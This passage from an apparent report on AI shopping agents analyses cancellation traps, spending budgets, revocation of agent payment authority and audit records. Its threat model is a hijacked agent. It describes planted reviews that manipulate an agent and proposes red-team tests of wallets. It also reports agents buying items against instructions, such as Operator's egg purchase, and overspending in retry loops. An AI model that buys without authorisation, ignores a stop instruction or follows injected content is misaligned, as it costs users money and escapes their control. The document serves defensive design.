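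A long cancellation process could still stop an unreliable agent. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time would complete Amazon's six clicks about 94% of the time, but the 32 actions that the FTC says Uber can require only about 72% of the time. At 99.9% reliability per action, it would complete all 32 about 97% of the time. Retrying helps if the failures are random, but not if the same confusing page stops the agent every time.

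Agents could also make unwanted renewals rare by cancelling in advance. The household's agent could accept a free trial and turn off the renewal on the same day, so that nobody is charged for forgetting. Some sellers would no doubt respond by ending the trial as soon as the customer cancelled, and others would stop offering trials, since they profit partly from people who forget. Careful customers, who now get cheap trials at the expense of forgetful ones, would lose out.

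Other sellers might replace tedious cancellation steps with fees or upfront payment. Adobe's cancellation fee would deter a user with an agent just as much as one without, and a yearly contract paid upfront leaves no further payments to cancel until it renews. As agents get better at navigating cancellation pages, regulators should pay more attention to how much leaving costs and whether the seller disclosed that cost at the start.

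Discounts for customers who try to cancel could also cause problems. An agent told to save money might threaten to cancel every membership each month to get the discounts, until sellers stopped offering them. It might also accept three months at half price when the household had asked it to cancel. The safe default is to finish cancelling and then tell the household about the offer.

Regulators now learn about most cancellation traps from complaints, long after people have lost money. They could also use agents to find these traps, by opening test accounts at a few hundred subscription services, having an agent cancel each one every month, and recording how many screens it took and any charges that followed. If a person ran one account at each service and an openly identified agent ran another, regulators could see which sellers make cancelling hard for everyone and which obstruct only agents.

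## Whether spending limits hold across many payments and agents

When a charge is hard to cancel, the household depends on its spending limits to keep the loss small. Its signed limits can hold that loss to $600 a month even when an attacker controls the agent, but only if somebody keeps an accurate total of what the agent has spent. Keeping that total gets difficult when payments arrive at the same moment, replies go missing or several agents share the money.

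### Why a budget is harder to enforce than a cap

To enforce the $150 cap, the wallet only has to check the amount of each payment. If the agent makes twenty purchases of $150 each, all twenty pass and the household loses $3,000. To enforce the $600 budget, the wallet has to keep a running total, so that it allows the first four purchases and refuses the fifth.

*SoK* classifies cumulative limits as "stateful" policies, meaning rules whose outcome depends on earlier events. Enforcing a budget requires a running total that is both shared and current. EMVCo's proposed record is intended to provide a shared total. Card statements are not current enough, because charges can take days to appear.

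The household could track spending fairly well today by giving the agent a prepaid card and loading $600 onto it each month. The card's issuer handles all charges, including delivery membership renewals, and would normally decline any that exceed the balance.

### Four ways to overspend

| What goes wrong | Household example | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Many payments under the cap | Twenty $150 orders cost $3,000 | A wallet or bank that handles all of them |
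| Simultaneous requests to different shops | With $500 already spent, orders for $80 and $90 both pass, and the total reaches $670 | Whoever keeps the total, if they handle requests one at a time |
| A retry after a lost reply | The agent pays twice for a $62.40 basket | The shop or payment processor, if both requests carry the same identifier |
| Sub-agents that each get the full allowance | Three sub-agents spend $600 each, or $1,800 | A wallet that counts all three against one budget |

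A shop can't easily notice many payments that are each under the cap, because it sees only its own orders and usually doesn't know the household's budget.

Even a wallet that keeps a running total can exceed its limit when requests arrive simultaneously. Suppose it reads the $500 total for two orders before adding either amount. It calculates $580 for one and $590 for the other and approves both, although together they bring the total to $670. Neither shop has reason to suspect a problem, because each sees only its own order.

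If a shop takes a $62.40 payment but its confirmation never arrives, the agent's software can't tell whether the payment failed. If it pays again, the bank sees two equal charges, which could also be two genuine orders.

Sub-agents are agents that the main agent starts and instructs, perhaps one for each shop. If each gets a copy of the $600 allowance, the household can overspend even if every sub-agent stays within its limit. If three sub-agents each start three more on the same terms, the nine new ones could spend $5,400 in total.

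Whether a limit holds also depends on where spending is counted. *Hardening x402* (2026) adds per-call and daily spending limits to the software an agent uses to pay through x402. These limits stop a seller from charging more than the user authorised. But according to the paper, someone who intercepts a signed payment could submit it again and debit the wallet twice. A daily total kept in the agent's software would not include the second debit, because that software sent only one payment.

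### Ceilings and running totals in current protocols

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) introduces the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets one agent pass limited authority to another. The user or their system signs a token with a spending ceiling. Each agent that passes the token on can lower the ceiling but not raise it. In Prakash's tests, the software rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

However, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* points out that the budget in each token is a ceiling, not a running balance. The software that runs the agents has to add up the spending itself. Three sub-agents with genuine $600 tokens can therefore spend $1,800 without forging or altering anything.

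AP2 requires a running total for a budget, but its rule against paying for several baskets with one open mandate applies only to the shopping agent. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

AP2's rule is also oddly worded. It gives the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, which is the language model, although the same document treats every language model as a potential attacker. The designers may have meant the agent's ordinary code, since they also require the agent to protect its receipts from the model. Even then, the protection depends on software that the agent provider runs.

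If an AP2 wallet doesn't add a payment to the running total as soon as it approves it, it could approve an $80 order and a $90 order at the same time, even if together they exceed the spending limit. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't specify how sub-agents should share a budget.

### Reserving money before a payment

Several designs from 2026 set money aside before sending a payment. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) keeps budget counters and reservations in storage that the agent can't change. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the software records each payment's maximum amount in a ledger before it requests a means of payment, such as a single-use virtual card with that limit.

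Reservation adds *H*, the amount held for payments whose outcome is unknown, to the usual check of past spending *S* and a new payment *a* against the budget *B*. The payment passes only if

*S* + *H* + *a* ≤ *B*

The wallet must check this and add *a* to *H* in one indivisible step, so that no other request can get in between. Here is how it could work near the end of the household's month:

| Event | Spent | Held | Available |
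|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has placed its routine orders | $440 | $0 | $160 |
| It requests a $120 bulk order, and the wallet holds the money | $440 | $120 | $40 |
| It requests $62.40 at another shop, and the wallet refuses | $440 | $120 | $40 |
| The reply about the bulk order gets lost | $440 | $120 | $40 |
| The agent retries the bulk order with the same identifier, and the wallet adds no new hold | $440 | $120 | $40 |
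| The bank confirms a final charge of $112, because one item was out of stock | $552 | $0 | $48 |

Releasing the $120 after ten minutes without a reply would let the agent spend $150 elsewhere. If it did, and the bulk order later went through for $112, the month's total would reach $702.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* gives a minimal example of this failure. A user allows two payments, and the main agent assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply is lost, so the software treats A as failed and returns its allowance. B spends that allowance as well. A's original payment then completes, so three payments go through when the user allowed two.

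Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a slow payment and a failed one look the same until an answer arrives. The wallet can safely release the money only when whoever executes the payment confirms that it didn't happen and can't happen later. If that confirmation never comes, the household has $120 less to spend that month. This is a nuisance for someone buying groceries, but it could matter a lot if the agent also pays the rent from the same budget.

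If an agent retries a payment request with the same identifier, the recipient can recognise it as a retry. In tests for *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents that buy access to online services, all ten repeated requests returned the original payment token instead of creating a new one. The system also blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a spent token. But if two sub-agents independently order the same groceries, they will send different identifiers and both orders can go through.

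The amount held must also be the most the shop can charge. If the bulk order includes meat that the shop weighs later, the final bill could be $124. The wallet should hold a little extra or issue a token capped at $120.

### Dividing the money among sub-agents

Sub-agents could share one budget, but each would have to check the remaining balance before every payment. The main agent can instead divide the money in advance, for example by giving three sub-agents $200 each from a $600 budget. If the allowances add up to no more than the budget, total spending stays within it even if the sub-agents never communicate.

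The drawback, as with Stripe's separate tokens, is that one sub-agent can run out of money while the others have plenty. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* shows that some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because if two agents can't communicate, a dollar that both are free to spend may get spent twice. A compromise is to give each sub-agent $100 and keep $300 in reserve for those that ask for more. A sub-agent that loses its connection can then spend only what it already has.

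When a main agent gives a sub-agent money to spend, its own budget must shrink by the same amount. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library of the same name that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from the main agent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $600 could give a sub-agent −$100 and end up with $700. That version also let agents keep running after they had used up their dollar budget. The rule was sound, but the code lacked the checks needed to enforce it. Sikaroudi fixed both bugs in the next version.

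A new sub-agent must also start with past spending already counted. If the main agent has spent $200 of its $600, the sub-agent should see $400 left. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that authority can't grow along a chain of agents if each one inherits its parent's past use. The proof concerns a score for potential damage, but the same arithmetic applies to money. But the proof only compares each agent with the one that started it. Two sub-agents that start together would each see $400 left and could spend $800 between them, unless they also share a count or divide the money.

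### The 63 documented overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) provides the most detailed record of budgets failing in practice. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects and confirmed 63 overruns between 2023 and 2026. These were bills for using AI models, not purchases. In a typical case, an agent kept retrying a failed step, and each attempt added to the bill. The worst overrun cost one user about $2,150, and another user spent $235 in four days.

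The catalogue has 47 further entries without a clear overrun, such as requests for a missing budget feature. Retry loops are the largest group, at 27 of the 110 total entries. Another 12 involve software with no proper overall budget, and 11 involve an agent handing work to several others. These groups are rough, because a second person's sorting agreed only moderately with the original.

Khan looked for projects with signs of budget trouble, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan also found no case in which software prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, but people rarely file bug reports when a budget works.

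The same mistakes could cause different losses in shopping. An agent can pay for thousands of model calls overnight, whereas a grocer would probably question dozens of identical deliveries. Gift cards and paid data are more like model calls, because nobody has to pack the order. But one duplicate grocery order costs far more than one duplicate call.

### What happened when researchers tested enforcement

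Khan also tested ways of enforcing a budget, using live AI models. In one test, a single agent with a two-cent budget got stuck in a retry loop. Five existing setups overspent in all 30 of their runs. Three limited the number of steps instead of the cost. The other two tracked the cost but checked it only after each call, so they always allowed one call too many. A wallet that counts only completed charges has the same flaw. Khan's software reserves money before each call, and it never overspent.

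In another test, three sub-agents shared a budget and each tried to make one call. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), but the software reserved 31 to be safe.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls made | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
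| Equal split | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal split | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any had recorded a cost. The lock made them check and reserve one at a time. It also blocked a second call that the 60-unit budget could have covered, because two calls cost only 46 units but required reservations of 62. Splitting the budget equally gave each sub-agent 20 units, too little to start. Reserving the right amount should be easier in shopping, because the checkout normally shows the price before the agent pays.

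Khan had set the models' randomness to zero, so the 30 runs were almost identical and amount to one clear demonstration. Another 160 runs, most with some randomness, are better evidence. In those, Khan's software never exceeded a budget or wrongly refused a call. With only one agent, a four-line counter that used the same cost estimates worked just as well, which suggests that the hard part is sharing a budget among several agents.

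### What is proved and what works in use

The 63 overruns happened in software people were using, while the evidence that budgets can hold comes mostly from mathematical models, simulators and small trials.

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most rigorous evidence in *TrustBound*, which studies a payment service that records every payment before allowing it to proceed. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that once the service stops accepting new payments, its record covers every payment that has happened or still could. They then built the service and ran it against a simulated payment provider.

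When several processes ran at once, the provider's answers sometimes arrived out of order and produced conflicting records. After the team fixed this, the conflict didn't return in any tested case. The proof was correct, but it assumed accurate information about each payment, and the program had mishandled that information. A company that used the service would still have to make sure that a real provider reports outcomes accurately and that no payment bypasses the service, as one made with a card saved with a shop would.

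| Work | Proved about a model | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Khan | Spending stays within the budget if cost estimates are high enough and providers report charges truthfully | Live model calls, including a trial with a five-cent budget in an existing agent framework |
| Nandi and colleagues | The service's record covers every past and possible payment | A working service with a simulated payment provider |
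| *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* | Actual and possible charges stay within the budget if every payment passes through a trusted gateway | Deliberate crashes in a small two-process system |
| *APEX* | Spending stays within the budget if the checks come before settlement | Small batches of replayed, invalid and repeated requests |

The *APEX* guarantee also holds only if each check counts every earlier approval. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass before either payment settles. Wang doesn't yet report results on whether AESP works as intended. The claim that it blocks at least 90% of unauthorised transactions is a hypothesis for later testing.

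None of this shows that a consumer wallet enforces a budget when a hijacked agent tries to exceed it. The claim that signed limits cap the loss is well supported for the designs but largely untested in actual products.

### Attacking a wallet with real money

Researchers could test products directly. They would open accounts with several wallets and set up three small online shops of their own, so that most of the money came back to them. Each account would have the household's limits at a hundredth of the size, with a cap of $1.50 per purchase and a budget of $6. A simple program could play the hijacked agent, since the limits are supposed to hold whatever the agent does. It would try to overspend in four ways:

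- It would place orders under the cap until the wallet refused one.
- It would send pairs of orders to different shops, between zero and two seconds apart.
- It would pay a shop that deliberately withheld its reply, then retry after a minute, an hour and a day.
- It would start three sub-agents and try to give each one the whole budget.

The researchers should also crash the wallet's software partway through some payments, which would require the company's help. In each test, they would record the largest overspend and how long the wallet held money for payments that never happened. They would also record any affordable orders the wallet refused, because a wallet that refused everything would pass a test that measured only overspending.

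If a wallet never overspent in 3,000 independent attempts, the researchers could be 95% confident that the chance per attempt was below 0.1%. That may not be enough, because an attacker who tries 1,000 times at a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The size of the worst overspend therefore matters more than the average. If a wallet sometimes lets one extra $1.50 order through, the household can set the limit slightly below the amount it can afford to lose. If each sub-agent can spend the full $6, the budget provides little protection, and the household should give every agent its own card with a small balance.

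## Whether revocation stops every payment

A budget limits how much an agent can spend, and revocation should stop it from spending the rest. Suppose the household loses trust in its agent on day 40 and presses a stop button in the agent's app. The agent may stop shopping at once. But a wallet, three shops and perhaps some sub-agents already hold something that lets money leave the household's account, and pressing the button doesn't necessarily notify any of them.

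### Eight places where authority persists

| What permits payments | Who can end it | How soon it ends | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The user | When the agent obeys | Everything else in this table |
| The agent's signing key | The agent provider | When the provider disables the key | Purchases the agent has already signed |
| An open mandate | A wallet that keeps a record of revoked mandates | At once in that wallet, but perhaps only at expiry elsewhere | Payment tokens the wallet has already issued |
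| A payment token | Whoever issued it | At once for new charges | Completed charges, and any card details the seller saved |
| A login permission at a shop | The user, in the shop's account settings, or the shop | At once, or when the agent's current access expires | Orders the agent has already placed |
| A shop's stored credential | The shop, while a bank can block its charges | Depends on the shop or bank | The contract behind the charges |
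| Sub-agents | The provider, or whoever checks their permissions | When each sub-agent's own permission ends | Orders they have already placed |
| A contract, such as the membership | The user, under the contract's terms | Often at the end of the billing period | Any fee for leaving early |

Telling the agent to stop is the quickest option but the least reliable, because a hijacked agent can ignore the instruction. Disabling its signing key works better, because without the key the agent can't use any of its AP2 mandates, including those that haven't started yet. Dakota's *Revoke a hosted agent (ALPHA)* describes an early payment product that destroys an agent's key when someone revokes the agent. The deletion can fail, so the agent's revoked status applies even if the key still exists.

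Revoking the main agent's token may not stop sub-agents that have their own tokens. An Internet-Draft, *draft-coetzee-oauth-spt-txn-tokens-03*, lets agents narrow the authority they pass on but never widen it, and uses a status list to revoke individual tokens. With a list like that, revoking the main agent's token stops its sub-agents only if whoever checks their tokens also checks the main agent's. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a research system called MiniScope handles a similar problem by invalidating session tokens when the user revokes the permission they depend on.

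The household may only want to pause the agent while investigating a strange charge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four states for an agent's credentials: registered, active, suspended and retired. Retiring an agent ends its authority but keeps its records, which the household might need in a dispute. The paper also lists a change of model as a trigger for revocation. If the provider swaps the model during the household's 90 days, the wallet could suspend the agent until somebody confirms they still want to use it.

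### Orders that go through after the agent has stopped

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far a purchase has got. If the household revokes while the agent is filling its $62.40 basket, the wallet can refuse to release a payment token. Once the shop has the token, somebody has to cancel it before the shop uses it to take payment. After the charge, the household needs the shop to cancel the order, and once the groceries have been delivered, only a return or a refund will help.

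Some purchases take days to complete. A closed payment mandate in AP2 can include a future payment date, so the agent could sign on day 39 for a payment on day 45. If the wallet checks the mandate only on receipt, revoking it on day 40 won't stop the payment.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example of a transaction that goes through after the user appears to have stopped it. The user cancels a task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that the agent's program has closed. But the agent had already reserved something with another company and put a job in a queue, and a program elsewhere picks up the job and completes the transaction. In the household's case, the job could be a grocery order that the shop charges for when it packs the delivery on Friday.

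An app that displays "cancelled" may mislead the user, because cancelling is often only a request. Under A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate with one another, a cancellation is an attempt to stop a task and doesn't guarantee that all the work behind it has stopped. This is sensible, since some work can't be undone.

Zhu and Wang's solution starts by retiring the old authority centrally, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each company that could complete a transaction then installs a "fence", a check at the last step that refuses anything relying on the retired authority. The companies also have to account for jobs in transit between them. Otherwise, one company could report that it has nothing left to send, and another could then report that it has received nothing, while a job is still on its way.

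In the tests, a transaction the agent had already scheduled went through in both runs where only the task was cancelled, and in one run where the authority was retired without a fence being installed. With a fence, the system rejected the transaction in both ordinary runs, after a restart, and when an out-of-date program tried again. The tests involved no outside companies, so they show that the method works in software but not that shops would install the fences.

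The system reports that the authority has stopped, that it hasn't, or that its status is unknown. If a shop doesn't answer, the status stays unknown however long the user waits. An agent's app could likewise tell the household that the wallet and two shops have confirmed the revocation but the third shop hasn't replied.

Revocation can also stop too much. Suppose two partners have each authorised the same agent and one withdraws permission. Shutting down the agent would wrongly stop the other partner's orders. But the agent also mustn't finish the withdrawing partner's orders by quietly charging them to the other. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue only if it moves to a permission that is sufficient by itself.

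### What AP2 requires

Version 0.2 of AP2 relies mainly on expiry and recommends short-lived mandates. It also advises agent providers to let users manage active mandates and to notify users about purchases, but it doesn't require either. The specification doesn't cover managing mandates from a separate wallet app.

As of August 2026, AP2's verification rules listed no check for revocation. A wallet or shop has to verify the chain of signatures, confirm that the closed mandate is consistent with the open one, and test every limit. A mandate that the household revoked an hour earlier could pass all of these checks. AP2 also has no specific error code for a revoked mandate, although a wallet could reject one with a more general code.

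AP2 wallets may still be able to check for revocation. The rules for verifying signatures refer to a separate draft, which could add a check. Mandates can also use any field from the credential format that AP2 builds on, including an optional one for looking up a credential's status. But a household can't assume that its wallet uses that field unless the specification requires it.

The agent has held all three of the household's dated mandates since the first day. If the stop button deletes only the current mandate on day 40, the agent appears to stop but can start spending another $600 on day 61. Deleting a mandate from the agent's app also doesn't stop payments by somebody who has copied both the mandate and the agent's key.

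BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* criticises AP2 version 0.1 because removing an agent from a list of trusted agents meant updating every payment processor by hand. BIAN is promoting its own governance layer, so it has an interest in finding gaps. But trusted lists are also a problem in version 0.2 when wallets and shops trust an agent provider to sign for its users. Removing the provider from their lists would cut off all of its users, so removal is unsuitable when a single household wants to stop its agent's payments.

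### Who can cancel a Stripe token

The business that runs an AI agent stores the customer's payment method in its Stripe account. It can revoke a shared payment token at any time, and the seller can't create a payment with the token afterwards. Stripe's documentation describes no way for the buyer to revoke a token directly, and its page *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* defines "revoked" as revoked by the issuer.

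The household's stop button therefore works only if the provider passes the instruction to Stripe for all three shops' tokens. If the provider is offline, bankrupt or in a dispute with the household, the household has to turn to its bank or wait for the tokens to expire. The example token in Stripe's reference lasts 24 hours, but a token that resets every month would have to last much longer.

Revoking a Stripe token at least records the time and reason for its deactivation, and Stripe notifies both the provider and the seller. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* shows that the seller can see the same reason. A provider could use this record to show the household exactly when each shop lost access.

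When a seller uses the token, Stripe creates a new payment method for that seller by copying the buyer's original. Stripe's guide says that revoking the token blocks payments with it, but doesn't say whether revocation also deletes the copy. PayPal has a clearer rule for a similar service, in which one merchant shares a customer's payment method with another. According to PayPal's *Revocation*, revoking the grant deletes the recipient's copy, and any later attempt to use it fails. PayPal offers the service only in a limited release, but its rule would suit agent payments well.

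Stripe's tokens can also contain a token from a card network. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Stripe is adding agentic tokens from Visa and Mastercard. Cancelling the network's token should stop every Stripe token that depends on it. So a bank that let customers do this in its app would give them a way to stop payments without relying on the provider.

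### "Search, but do not buy"

In August 2026, the AI professor Aashis Luitel described in Fortune how an old login permission can override a new instruction. In his hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 without buying it, and the agent orders one anyway. OpenAI's Operator did much the same when it bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler.

Weeks earlier, the user had connected the agent to their account at the shop. This lets the agent's software obtain access tokens, which work like temporary keys to the account, and use them to check out. The shop receives a valid token and takes the order. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent provider, so the shop never receives it.

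The user has given a narrower instruction for one task but left the broader permission in place, so strictly speaking they haven't revoked anything. This is an easy mistake, because people reasonably expect their latest instruction to override a permission they granted weeks ago.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn each task into signed limits, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases, which the shop would check before accepting an order. More simply, shops could offer separate permissions for searching and buying. Most people who want help finding a shirt could then grant only permission to search.

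The user normally has to use the shop's account settings to end a login permission completely. Even then, some shops may accept the agent's current access token until it expires, because their systems check only the token's signature and expiry date. A user who gave the agent a password instead has to change the password and sign out every device.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, covers agents whose authority is "transparent, documented, limited and revocable", according to Fortune. A court or regulator would have to decide whether authority counts as revocable when the user has to visit a separate settings page at each shop to withdraw it.

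### When the bank replaces the card

Getting a new card number will usually stop an agent that has only the old number, but it may not stop charges from a shop that stores the card.

Visa and Mastercard run services that update stored card details. When a bank replaces a card, it can send the new number and expiry date to the network, and participating sellers can update their records before the next charge. A seller that stores a network token may not need to do anything, because the network can link the same token to the new card. The $15 membership charges could therefore continue even if the household reported its card stolen.

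These services help keep home insurance, for example, from lapsing because a card expired. But they also weaken the accidental safeguard that Einav and colleagues measured, because fewer people have to decide whether to keep a subscription when their card is replaced. Some banks let cardholders opt out of updating, which is worth doing before replacing a card to escape unwanted charges.

The card networks also run stop-payment services. A bank can register a stop instruction for a particular seller, and the network then declines matching charges even if the bank's own systems can't identify them. Visa's decline codes distinguish between stopping one payment, ending one authorisation and ending all of them. These services give banks one way to honour a customer's legal right to stop a payment, where the customer has one.

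The household's instruction to its bank has to match the right charges. If the bank blocks every charge from the shop, it stops payments for groceries as well as for the membership. If it blocks only charges of exactly $15, a price rise to $16 could get through. Blocking payments also doesn't end the contract, so the household still has to cancel with the shop, even if the shop makes that difficult.

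### How much a delay can cost

The household's exposure after it revokes is the most it could still lose:

*E* = min(*R*, *v* × *d*) + *P* + *C*

*R* is the money left in the budget, *v* is the agent's maximum spending rate, and *d* is the revocation delay for new purchases. *P* is the total of payments already in progress, and *C* is the total of future charges from contracts left running.

Suppose the agent has spent $87.60 of its $600 for days 31 to 60, and the wallet is holding another $62.40 for a basket that is being checked out. That leaves $450. Suppose also that an attacker controls the agent and can make it spend $150 every ten minutes. The last column of the table adds the $62.40 basket and $180 for a year of the $15 monthly membership.

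| Revocation delay | Possible spending without a budget | New purchases with $450 left | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $242.40 |
| 10 minutes | $150 | $150 | $392.40 |
| 30 minutes | $450 | $450 | $692.40 |
| 1 hour | $900 | $450 | $692.40 |
| 1 day | $21,600 | $450 | $692.40 |

The agent has spent everything it can after 30 minutes, so a faster response would have helped only if it came before then. A provider's promise to stop an agent "within the hour" offers no protection against this attack, and only the budget limits the loss. Without a budget on the card, every extra hour would cost the household up to $900.

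*R* must include every budget that the agent can still use. If revocation does not cancel the mandate for days 61 to 90, the exposure rises by $600 once that mandate starts.

Cancelling the membership on the same day saves $180 over the next year, while cutting the delay from ten minutes to zero saves at most $150. A stop button should therefore also show the user every recurring charge that the agent started.

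Delay matters much less if the agent is working properly and the household no longer wants it. If routine orders come to $440 a month, a day's delay lets through about $15 of groceries, which the household would probably eat anyway.

Limiting how often an agent can pay can be as useful as revoking its authority faster. AP2's recurrence limit has a daily setting, which requires about a day between payments. The household's agent places only nine routine orders a month, so the limit would rarely delay one. A hijacked agent could make only one $150 purchase in the first day, giving the household hours instead of minutes to respond. This works only if the wallet enforces the gap across all the household's mandates.

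### Short-lived permissions and status checks

A short-lived permission expires on its own, even if shops never learn that the user has revoked it. Alternatively, a wallet or shop can run a status check to confirm that the permission is still in force before accepting a payment. With either method, revocation takes effect after some delay.

If a permission lasts an hour, a hijacked agent may have almost the whole hour left when the user revokes it. In the household example, that is long enough to spend the full $450. A five-minute permission would allow at most one $150 purchase.

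But the household wants its agent to shop for 90 days, so something has to keep renewing these permissions. Renewing one every five minutes would take 25,920 renewals, or 29 if the agent requests a new permission only when it tries to buy something. The evidence on approval prompts suggests that a person won't keep up even 29 for long, so software has to do it. That software must check whether the user has revoked the agent's authority, or it will keep renewing permissions after revocation. Short expiry therefore still requires a status check at each renewal.

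Status checks can be out of date when companies rely on saved copies. oid4pay, a small project, publishes a list showing whether the user has revoked each mandate. Suppose the project rebuilt the list every minute and shops downloaded it every five minutes. A revocation could then take up to six minutes to reach a shop, which is long enough for one more purchase in the household's example. The average delay would be three minutes if the user revoked at a random moment.

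A shop could avoid that wait by contacting the service before each payment, but it would need a rule for when the service is down. Refusing every payment means the groceries don't arrive, while accepting them gives an attacker a reason to knock the service offline. Live checks also let the service's operator see when and where the household shops. A downloaded list reveals much less because the shop fetches the status of many mandates at once.

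It makes sense to combine short lifetimes with status checks, because a short lifetime limits the damage if a status update arrives late or not at all. The draft specification of ardurai, another small project, requires short lifetimes even where status checks are available. It recommends a maximum of one hour for one type of permission and five minutes for another.

The amount of checking can also depend on the risk. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a low-risk payment can rely on a saved status but a high-risk one needs a live check. The risk depends on factors such as the amount, whether the payment can be reversed, and whether the payer has used the payee before. Its authors work for ChainIT, which sells the system, and the paper describes the design without testing how well it performs. The household's wallet might accept a five-minute-old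 status for a $40 grocery order but require a live check for gift cards.

Whichever method a company uses, it should know how old its information about a mandate's status is. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of agents, requires a status result to include its source, the time of the observation and how fresh it is. Without these details, a company might not be able to tell whether a result of "valid" dates from before the household revoked the mandate.

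The wallet can enforce a revocation more easily than the shops can. Under AP2, it must approve each payment before releasing a token, so if the household revokes the agent's authority in the wallet, the wallet can refuse the next purchase using only its own records. This stops new tokens almost immediately. If the household revokes in the agent's app, the delay depends on how quickly the provider tells the wallet, if it does at all.

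The FIDO Alliance could make prompt revocation a common requirement in the standards it is developing from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* names revocation as a goal for letting agents sign in to accounts. The paper's summary of the payments work mentions user-controlled boundaries and verifiable authorisation, but not revocation. A payment standard should at least require the wallet to check for revocation before issuing a token, and to cancel any unused tokens when the user revokes the agent's authority.

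## What records prove and who bears the loss

Suppose the household revokes its agent's authority on day 40, then finds a $140 charge from one of its three shops dated day 41 and wants the money back. Who pays is a legal question, but someone first has to work out what happened.

### What an audit has to answer

An audit has to establish what the household authorised, what the agent saw and chose, what the shop charged, and whether the agent still had authority. AP2's mandates and receipts provide some of the evidence for each.

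| Question | AP2 record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What did the household authorise? | The open mandates | The conversation behind them, and any wishes the limits can't express |
| What did the agent see? | The checkout document the shop signed | Reviews, hidden instructions and the products it rejected |
| What did the agent choose? | The closed mandates | Its reasons |
| What did the shop charge? | The payment receipt | Membership renewals, and whether the goods arrived |
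| Was the authority still in force? | The expiry date, if the open mandates have one | Whether and when the household revoked |

In a dispute, AP2 requires the investigator to recalculate the hash of the checkout document, confirm that the mandates refer to it, and match each receipt to its mandate. If they all match, the shop can't plausibly claim that the basket or the price was different. The investigator must also check the basket against the checkout limits again. For the payment mandate, the dispute rules refer to the payment processor's checks, which don't mention limits, so a careful investigator would also compare the $140 with the $150 cap.

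According to the specification, records that pass these checks can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. They don't show that the user read it. If the agent provider signed the mandates in the user's place, the records are weaker still, because they prove only that the provider vouched for the user's consent. In a dispute between the household and the provider, the main evidence of what the household agreed to would then come from the provider.

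The records also don't show whether a bad purchase resulted from an attack or a mistake. If a planted review leads the agent to buy a $140 gift card, the mandates look the same as if the agent had chosen badly on its own. Who pays can depend on which it was, and finding out requires the provider's logs of the pages the agent read.

Delays in passing on a revocation can also make it hard to prove who was at fault. Suppose the household presses the stop button at 14:05, the wallet releases a payment token at 14:06, and the provider passes the revocation on at 14:10. The wallet did nothing wrong, and the provider's five-minute delay let the payment through. To show this, each company would have to record when it received the revocation and when it acted, but AP2 has receipts only for purchases, not for revocations.

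### Why a bank may see only the payment

A bank's record of an ordinary card payment shows the seller, the amount and the date, but not what the shopper told the agent to buy. In November 2026, The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large American banks, held a panel on how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to agents. PYMNTS reports from the panel that a shopping task could give an agent access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires.

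AP2 would help only partly, because it splits the evidence. The shop holds the checkout records, while the wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network hold the payment records. Only the agent's side holds both. A bank that runs the wallet can see the limits and the payment receipt, but must ask the shop or the provider what was in the basket. A bank whose card is stored in another company's wallet may have neither set of records.

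The specification doesn't cover how long companies must keep these records or how a bank can obtain them. It suggests that a future version could let companies request the checkout mandate automatically, using the transaction number in the payment mandate. Until then, the only complete set of records may belong to the provider, which has an interest in the outcome.

Other rules give payment providers and sellers some reason to keep good records. Visa requires agent payment providers to register, authenticate the user's instruction and preserve transaction details, according to Goodwin. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that if a cardholder says a payment was unauthorised, the card issuer can often pass the loss back to the seller unless the seller can prove authorisation.

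### Actual and apparent authority

An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct reasonably lead it to think it may do. This authority can be express, as when someone asks for two concert tickets at up to $400 each. It can also be implied, as when someone asks for their regular grocery order every Sunday, which leaves the agent some discretion over how to complete it.

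Apparent authority depends on what other people reasonably believe because of the principal's conduct. If a household has paid for 20 of its agent's orders at one shop, the shop can reasonably assume that the 21st is authorised. The agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission.

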